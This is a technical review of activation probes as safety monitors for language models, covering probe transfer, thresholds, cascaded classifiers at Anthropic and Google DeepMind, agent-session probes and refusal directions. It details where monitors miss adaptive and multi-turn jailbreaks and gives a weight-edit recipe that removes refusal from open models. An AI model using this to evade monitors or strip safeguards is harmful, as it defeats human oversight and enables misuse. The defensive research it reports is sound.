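Developers replace their models often, and each new version changes the activations that a probe reads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that an old probe can still work on a new version. It tested four base models, which have learned only to predict text, and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was fine-tuned on text this stronger model had written.

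The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, while the mean-difference direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

Geometry explains most of this. If the difference between the classes rotates by an angle θ away from the probe's direction w, its component along w is still cos θ of its length, or 82% at 35 degrees. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and their means are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reducing d to 82% of its original value therefore lowers an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.89.

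The distilled Llama model comes close to this prediction. A new probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.897 for the old probe. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, slightly more than the angles imply. A trained probe's weights don't point exactly along the difference between the averages, so some of the rotation may not affect its scores.

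Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction about as much as it rotated directions built from arbitrary splits of the same prompts, so a rotation of this size isn't specific to harmfulness. All four model families start from Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 and use the same distillation recipe, so other successor models need to be tested separately. A model trained on the probe's own score is a harder case and needs refit probes.

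### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Shifting or halving every score can make a threshold useless. In this invented example, the threshold is 1 and every score from the new source is 1.5 lower than the matching score from the familiar source.

| Source | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3.0, 2.2, 1.4, 1.1 | 0.6, 0.1, −0.8, −1.5 | 4 of 4 |
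| New | 1.5, 0.7, −0.1, −0.4 | −0.9, −1.4, −2.3, −3.0 | 1 of 4 |

Within each source, every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1 in both rows. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 for the new source would catch all four harmful prompts with no false positives.

A shift like this occurs when the new source's format moves all its activations by the same vector d. The score becomes w·(h + d) + b, which adds w·d to the score of every prompt from that source. If we mix the two sources, the AUROC falls to 0.94 because two harmful prompts from the new source score below two harmless ones from the familiar source. Calculating the AUROC separately for each dataset hides this problem.

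The real probes had this problem severely. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The probes also ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably on OR-Bench, so a new threshold would recover only part of the loss. For new applications, Kale and Vishwanath also tested a threshold that flags 1% of the application's own normal traffic.

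### Why the high-stakes probes did better

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They trained the probes entirely on synthetic text and got a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, conversations with harmful requests and social media posts about mental health.

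Much of the difference probably comes from how they made the training data:

1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same subject area and with the same kinds of people.
2. For each pair it wrote two messages that were as similar as possible, in the same language, tone, style and approximate length.
3. GPT-4o rated the messages, and the researchers dropped those that were ambiguous.
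4. They trained a word-count classifier to find giveaway words such as "crisis" and "minor", and removed the messages that relied on them most.

This left about 8,000 messages. The two classes share a source and a style, so recognising either does little to help a probe tell the classes apart. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, each class had its own source. Kale and Vishwanath removed most of the false alarms by changing only the training data, which supports this explanation.

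The probes also differed in which activations they used. Wang and colleagues mainly used the last token at the last layer, while the best high-stakes probes combined all the tokens at a middle layer. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently badly. Model size matters less, since the high-stakes method still had an AUROC of 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, while Wang and colleagues' probes failed on a 70-billion-parameter one.

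Detecting high-stakes conversations may also be easier than detecting harmful requests. The stakes depend mostly on the situation a conversation describes, and signs of that tend to run through the whole text, whereas a request's harmfulness can depend on a single word or an unstated purpose.

The test was also kinder. Each test set contained equal numbers of both classes from a single source, without the ambiguous cases, and McKenzie and colleagues reported AUROC, which needs no threshold. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so part of the score may reflect GPT-4o's own idea of high stakes. (Human annotators agreed with its labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.)

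The high-stakes probes perform less well at a strict threshold. When the threshold allowed 1% of low-stakes conversations to be flagged, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The word "emergency" could still cause a false alarm. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted that word.

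A few examples from the setting where a probe will be used help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues report in a summary of their work that 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

### One direction or many

If fraud, weapons and racial hatred each had a separate direction, a probe trained on some kinds of harm would miss others. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 categories of harm. At every layer except the second to last, the 55 weight vectors were nearly parallel, with one direction accounting for at least 95% of their total squared length.

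The design of the experiment may have produced some of this. Each probe compared 10 harmful prompts with the same 10 harmless ones, so all 55 weight vectors may share a component that represents being unlike those 10 harmless prompts. Suppose each weight vector is the sum of a shared part of length 5 and a category-specific part of length 1, with the shared part and all 55 specific parts at right angles to each other. The shared part then makes up 25/26 of the squared length, or 96%, which passes the test even though there are 55 other directions. The probes also generalised poorly, with about 65% accuracy on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets.

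Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so harm was still readable without the direction that had detected it best.

David and Fomin found that detection transferred better to a new source of malicious prompts in some models than in others. They trained on some sources and tested on another. Without an appended instruction, the AUROC was 0.93 on Llama, 0.96 on Qwen and 0.74 on Gemma. Adding the instruction raised Gemma's AUROC to 0.93. So a single direction can cover many kinds of harm fairly well, at least in some models, but it doesn't capture everything a model represents about harm.

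### Predicting, pushing and needing

A direction in a model's activations can predict a behaviour without controlling it. Prediction is enough for a probe that only monitors, but anyone who wants to use the direction to change the model's behaviour also has to test whether shifting activations along it has that effect.

The tests differ in what they do to the activation. Suppose the harm direction is the unit vector v = (1, 0) and an activation is h = (3, 2). A probe only reads the component along v, which is 3. Pushing subtracts a multiple of v, and subtracting 4v gives (−1, 2), which lies on the harmless side. Removing the direction computes h − (h·v)v, which gives (0, 2) and leaves no component along v. If the model's behaviour changes after a push, the direction can influence that behaviour, whereas a change after removal shows that the original behaviour depended on the direction.

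Shah and colleagues found that pushing Llama's activations along the dominant direction cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2-7B, the rate stayed at 100%. Removing the direction had little effect on Llama, which gave safe replies to 89 of 100 harmful prompts before the removal and 91 after. Removing all 55 directions also gave 91.

Their safety scores for these 100 prompts come from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that Llama Guard often gives low risk scores to incoherent replies. A strong push can make a model incoherent, so it may look safer than it is.

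Yeo and colleagues looked for features that influence refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary. Some of the features they found were for harmful content and others were for refusing. Suppressing the harm features lowered the probability that the reply began with "I", as in "I am sorry", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

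The features that detect a particular kind of harm didn't always have much influence on refusals. In Llama, suppressing the features specific to one category, such as violence or drugs, did little to stop refusals, while suppressing the features shared by all categories did much more. The method generally suppresses a feature by multiplying it by a negative number, which reverses the feature instead of deleting it. Because this is a strong intervention, it shows more clearly that a feature can influence refusals than that refusals depend on it.

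A proper test of whether the model needs the direction removes it at every token, lets the model reply, and compares the change in behaviour with the change from removing the same number of random directions. It also checks that the model can still do ordinary tasks. A clear change in behaviour is good evidence that the model was using the direction. No change is harder to interpret, because later layers may rebuild what the test removed. The model may also hold the same information in other directions, as Shah and colleagues' retrained probes suggest.

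## Running a probe in a live service

Most of the test sets described so far contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but nearly all traffic in a live service is harmless. This makes false positives a much bigger problem than they appear in testing.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 exchanges (a user's request and the model's reply) is harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, the probe would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 false alarms for every harmful exchange it catches. If a service refused everything the probe flagged, almost all the exchanges it refused would be harmless. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common harm is.

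The probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% to raise only one false alarm for every true one. Few probes could catch much harm at that rate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe for high-stakes interactions caught only 43% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

Services therefore use a cascade, in which a flag from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the example, a slower classifier has to check 10,089 exchanges, about 1% of the traffic. If it also flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones, the service refuses about 86 harmful exchanges and 50 harmless ones. The same classifier running alone on all the traffic would catch 95 harmful exchanges and wrongly refuse about 5,000 harmless ones. The cascade therefore catches about ten fewer harmful exchanges, but it avoids 99% of the false refusals and uses about a hundredth of the compute.

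This calculation assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. A toxicology student's question that confuses the probe is probably more likely than an average question to confuse the second classifier too, so the real gain is smaller. The second classifier also never runs on the exchanges that the probe misses, so designers set the probe's threshold low and accept more escalations.

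### Anthropic's streaming probe

Cunningham and colleagues designed their cascade to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous defence used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and attackers found ways to make the prompt and the reply each look harmless on its own. The team replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, a single language model that judges the reply in the context of the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. They then put a smaller language model in front of it to screen the traffic, and later replaced the smaller model with a linear probe.

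Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found some evidence that a probe could do this job. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

The newer probe reads the activations of every layer at once. On recorded jailbreaks, it missed about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that read fewer layers missed more. Reading every layer still takes little compute. For a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token (one multiplication and one addition for each weight). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

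The probe has to score every token as the reply streams out, but the training labels only show whether the whole exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training method in two ways to deal with this.

One change is to average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. If 15 of them score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so a single high-scoring token doesn't trigger a flag. Much shorter and much longer windows gave worse results.

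The other change is to the loss. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them goes on to something harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy, applied at every token, pushes the scores for the shared opening up in one exchange and down in the other. The probe ends up giving the opening a probability of 0.5, even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token t by

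wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all the tokens, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. The table applies this to an invented harmful exchange with five scored positions.

| Position | Averaged score | Loss for the label "harmful" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (harmless opening) | −3 | 3.05 | 0.2% |
| 2 (harmless opening) | −3 | 3.05 | 0.2% |
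| 3 (harmless opening) | −2 | 2.13 | 0.6% |
| 4 (harmful content) | 1 | 0.31 | 11.8% |
| 5 (harmful content) | 3 | 0.05 | 87.2% |

With equal weights, the total loss would be 1.72, and 96% of it would come from the opening, so training would mostly teach the probe to call harmless text harmful. With the softmax weights, the loss is only 0.10, and the opening has 1% of the weight, so scoring it as harmless adds very little to the loss.

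In a harmless exchange, the same formula penalizes false alarms. If the scores are −3, −3, 3, −3 and −3, equal weights give a loss of 0.65, while the softmax weights give 3.02 because almost all the weight falls on the one high score. The larger penalty is useful in a streaming service, where a single false flag can cut off the rest of a good reply. In Anthropic's tests, each of the two changes reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

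In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window:

Aₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)Aₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the new token's raw score, Aₜ₋₁ is the previous average and α sets how quickly the average moves. With α = 0.1, a token that scores 8 raises an average of −2 only to −1. The server stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### Adding the second classifier

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score combines both:

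z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, and the exchange passes if the threshold is zero.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues checked this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The team chose the weights on the same data they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a cascade of a probe and a language-model monitor outperformed either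 alone.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the complete system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system makes decisions but doesn't act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals may be mistakes. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most one refusal in five could be correct. Someone with 5,000 harmless exchanges a year would get two or three wrongful refusals if the errors were spread evenly. Chemists and biologists would likely get more, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

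Take the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on all traffic as 1. The cascade of two language models ran a first model, which needs about a third as much compute, on all traffic and the Haiku classifier on about 10% of it, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With a probe that needs almost no compute as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated to the Haiku classifier, the total is 0.055, about an eighth of what the two-model cascade used.

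The next table compares the four systems. A "serious jailbreak" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer giving at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-teaming attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
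| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the cascade with a probe, competing for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and it didn't get the model to answer all eight questions.

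The fall in cost is large and easy to explain, but the ranking by robustness is based on very few serious jailbreaks. If the cascade with a probe were no more robust than the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The campaigns also differed in other ways, since Anthropic changed the protected models and replaced half of the eight questions along the way.

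An attack that gets all eight questions answered may still exist, even though none has been found. Red-teamers in the reward programme found no such attack on the cascade of two language models either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced a different problem, which was detecting harmful requests that may occupy only a few lines of a long prompt. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete code repositories. Their probes check the user's input, not the model's reply, for requests for help with cyberattacks.

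Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails when a short harmful request sits in a very long prompt. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 4 each and all the other tokens score −2. In a 300-token prompt the mean is 2, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt the mean is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the harmful request.

Attention pooling, which uses trained weights to favour important tokens, still has the problem when prompts are long enough. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 200 harmful tokens have more than 99% of the total weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt they have only 3%, and the score is −1.8.

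Max pooling, which keeps only the highest score, avoids this dilution, but a million tokens give it a million chances to produce a false positive. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected, the max of rolling means, is a compromise between averaging and max pooling:

1. A small neural network transforms each token's activation.
2. From the result, the probe computes a value for how harmful the token looks and a weight for how much the token should count.
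3. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, it takes the weighted average of the values.
4. The highest of these averages becomes the score.

The probe does this with ten separate sets of trained weights, called heads. A harmful passage only has to dominate its own ten tokens. A single odd token has less effect because the probe averages it with its neighbours.

These are some of the results, including those for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model the team prompted to do the same task. Adaptive attacks are requests that another language model has rewritten to get past the defences.

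| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest token per head | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

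The selected probe was trained without long prompts. Training on long prompts also works, and an attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks. But training it took 22 times the resources, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. A version of the highest-token design with 20 heads instead of ten wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues use a weighted error to set thresholds and compare detectors. The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity. As an example using only the first two kinds of error, suppose a higher threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of attacks. Its weighted error is (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10)/55 = 1.4%. If a lower threshold flags 2% and misses 4%, its error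 is 2.2%. The higher threshold has the lower weighted error, although it misses more than twice as many attacks.

The choice of weights has a large effect. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the detectors were missing too many. Raising the weight reduced the share of long attacks that the selected probe missed from 10% to 3%, and the share of adaptive attacks from 70% to 42%. It also increased the share of short ordinary prompts flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%.

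### A cascade with two thresholds

Anthropic's system escalates everything above one threshold. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds and lets the probe decide the clear cases in both directions:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt without a second check.
- If the score is between the two, a language model decides.

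This saves more calls to the language model, but nothing can correct the probe when it confidently classifies a harmless prompt as harmful. Anthropic's design always gets a second score before refusing a prompt.

To choose the thresholds, the team starts from a system that sends every prompt to the language model. It then saves calls by letting the probe either pass the lowest-scoring prompts or flag the highest-scoring ones. Each call saved changes the total error by the difference between the probe's error on that prompt and the language model's. The team repeatedly chooses whichever option adds less error per call saved, which gives the lowest error for each number of calls. Skipping a call sometimes reduces the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

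Choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds can give an average cost between those of the two pairs. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could then resubmit the same request until it got through. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The share of prompts it sent to Flash is 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

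A cascade doesn't fix the two weakest results in the table. The selected probe missed 42% of adaptive attacks and 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which a harmless-looking conversation gradually becomes malicious. Flash isn't sent the attacks that the probe confidently passes, and it also missed a fifth of the adaptive attacks. More training data might help with multi-turn attacks, because they made up only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

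### Finding the harmful step in a long session

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, of which only a few are harmful. If a monitor flags only the session as a whole, the operator doesn't know which command to block. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe meant to locate the harmful step. The researchers work at Reflection AI and built the probe for the company's model, Beam.

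A language model split the training sessions into more than a million chunks, such as one request or one action with the reasoning behind it, and labelled each chunk separately. The probe has about 350,000 weights and reads one layer. It carries a memory of 128 numbers from token to token, and training determines what that memory keeps. Anthropic's running average also carries information forward, but only as a single number updated by a fixed rule.

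Alfano and colleagues trained the same type of probe with chunk labels and with one label per session. They measured AUROC only at false positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. Chunk labels were much better for locating harmful requests, scoring 0.900 against 0.641 for session labels. For deciding whether a session contained any harm at all, session labels were slightly better, at 0.958 against 0.947. An operator who only wants to pick out sessions for later review therefore doesn't need the more expensive chunk labels.

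Alfano and colleagues mainly compared the probe with Kimi K3, a language model that judged each chunk from a written policy. They set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On the test data, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks and Kimi caught 72.7%. Part of this gap arises because the probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. The probe still had a higher AUROC, 0.884 against 0.781. The gap was much smaller for whole sessions, where the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi caught 92.6%. The same labelling process produced the training and test labels, which also favours the probe.

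The probe often flags harmful sessions late. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, it raised its first flag before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 and after that chunk in 795. It flagged nothing in the other 168.

The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 real, harmless coding sessions (0.56%), some of which were over a million tokens long. This is a lower rate than the arithmetic for sessions of that length might suggest. With the same thresholds, the probe flagged about 7% of the harmless sessions from deployment data, another case where the false-positive rate at a given threshold depended on the data source. Language models that judged each coding session as a whole flagged at most 0.09% of them.

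Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If flagged attacks are counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't adapt as a persistent attacker on a live service could. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unflagged.

The four companies' probes differ in how they treat each token, how they combine tokens, and what their training labels cover. This table is based on a comparison by Alfano and colleagues.

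| Developer | Calculation at each token | How the probe combines tokens | What one label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | weighted sum | running average | one turn |
| Google DeepMind | small neural network | weighted averages over short windows, then the highest | the whole input |
| OpenAI | small neural network | attention that fades with distance | one turn |
| Reflection AI | small neural network | trained memory | one chunk |

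More elaborate designs seem to make better use of large datasets. Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training data, while Reflection AI's more elaborate design was still improving at a million chunks. With 10,000 chunks, a network without memory located harm about as well as the one with memory, which did better only when both had more data. A team with a few thousand examples therefore has little reason to copy the largest design.

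### Inside the serving software

A probe needs little arithmetic, but getting the right activations to it on a busy server takes work. The server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch changes at every step, so the software has to track which row of activations belongs to which user and token. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

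A probe still produces a score when it is given the wrong vector, so mistakes can go unnoticed. In some models, for example, vLLM returns a layer's own output separately from the running sum that the probe was trained on, and code that takes the first value gives the probe the wrong one. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

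The operator also has to decide whether the model should wait for the probe. Khatri's library offers both options. An inline probe runs before the next token and can stop the reply. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue, so it adds no delay, but it can only observe. If the queue fills up, the library discards the oldest activations by default, so the probe may miss the harmful part.

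An inline probe can crash or take too long to return a score. The operator can then let the reply continue unchecked, which may let harmful text through, or stop it, which denies the user a full reply because of a technical fault. Khatri suggests stopping the reply when unchecked output would be worse than an incomplete reply. On vLLM, waiting for one user's probe delays all the other replies in the same batch.

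Even a successful stop comes at least one token late on vLLM, because vLLM schedules a complete step before it checks for cancelled requests. A service can keep the extra text from the user by holding back each token until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues tested this with Beam on four GPUs and 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU just for the probe, total output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20%.

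Rounding differences seem to matter much less. The same prompt can produce slightly different activations depending on batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) moved probes between numerical set-ups in 1,392 tests on prompt activations, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

### Where probes are in use

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use cascades with a probe as the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues say that their system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the traffic figures in their main text come from the shadow deployment.

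OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its own agents for misaligned behaviour, which is a different purpose from catching harmful users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with activation probes at the bottom, in "Layer 0". Above them, in order, are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and human responders. This is a longer version of the same cascade, starting with the detector that needs the least compute.

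When a detector flags a request, a service can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with the same weights as its restricted model Claude Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. When its classifiers detect a request in one of the restricted areas, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers and the user is told, according to an announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. These classifiers may not be probes, but the same response would work with a probe. False positives do less harm this way, because a harmless user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, so an operator can set a lower threshold.

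A detector protects only the traffic it runs on. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

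## Turning a detected signal into a refusal without retraining

A model can comply with a request even when its activations show that the request is harmful. Refusal seems to depend on a partly separate signal. Some jailbreaks suppress that signal, but a probe can still detect that the request is harmful. An operator can then use the probe's output to stop the reply or switch the model to a refusal, without changing its original weights.

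### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a fixed template, which adds a few tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these tokens. This suggested that the refusal often forms at these tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

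Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary data can't show whether an activation reflects harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. They located one cluster of activations for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to.

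| Exception | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request reflect whether it is harmful, while those at the end of the template reflect how the model will behave. The last template token is a convenient place to read, but a probe there may therefore miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

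The average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and a similar calculation at the second gives a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Adding either direction to the activations makes models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal alone doesn't show which signal has changed.

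One experiment separates the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. The model reads that a user wants to make a cake, and has to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. It normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

The two directions clearly have different effects, but the second result is weaker evidence than it looks because "No" is also a typical refusal word. When the user wants to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes that to "No". The direction may push the model towards "No" whatever the request, so the cake result can't show that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues agreed, in reply to a reader's question, that the direction may bring out refusal words directly,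 a shallower effect than a decision to decline.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, which classifies a request by its nearest harmfulness cluster. On persuasion jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal.

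### The refusal direction and its removal

The refusal direction comes from earlier work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found the direction in each one like this:

1. Run 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model. At every layer and template token, calculate the mean difference between the two groups.
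2. Test each of the resulting vectors on separate instructions. Removing a good candidate stops refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it causes refusals of harmless ones.
3. Keep the candidate that does both best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

Adding the chosen vector made a Gemma model decline to list the benefits of yoga and warn that yoga could be dangerous. The models stopped refusing most harmful instructions when the vector was removed at every layer and token.

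The removal can also be permanent. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − r rᵀW

means that no layer can add anything along r. The edit takes no training and no examples of harmful replies. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, it raised the share that three Qwen models answered from between 7% and 9.5% to between 78% and 84%. For Llama-2 7B the share was only 23% with the default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), but 80% without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for released weights, because whoever runs them can leave the system prompt out.

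Shah and colleagues got a very different result when they removed a harm direction from Llama, which refused as often as before. Both studies started from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. But Arditi and colleagues read activations at the template tokens and chose the vector for its effect on behaviour, while Shah and colleagues trained probes to classify prompts.

Removing refusal doesn't remove the harm signal. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared chat models before and after this weight edit removed their refusal direction. The AUROC for detecting harmful requests differed by at most 0.003. Base models scored almost as well, so the signal doesn't seem to come from learning to refuse. Most of the models had only 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

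In the same study, a harm direction from the request's tokens and a refusal direction from the last template token were about 73° apart, yet each detected harm in the activations the other came from, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds depends on how it reads the model, so a wide angle doesn't prove that the model has two separate concepts. The mismatched requests that Zhao and colleagues used are better evidence of separate concepts.

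### Refusals of different kinds

Models also decline requests that are too vague, that need abilities they lack or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

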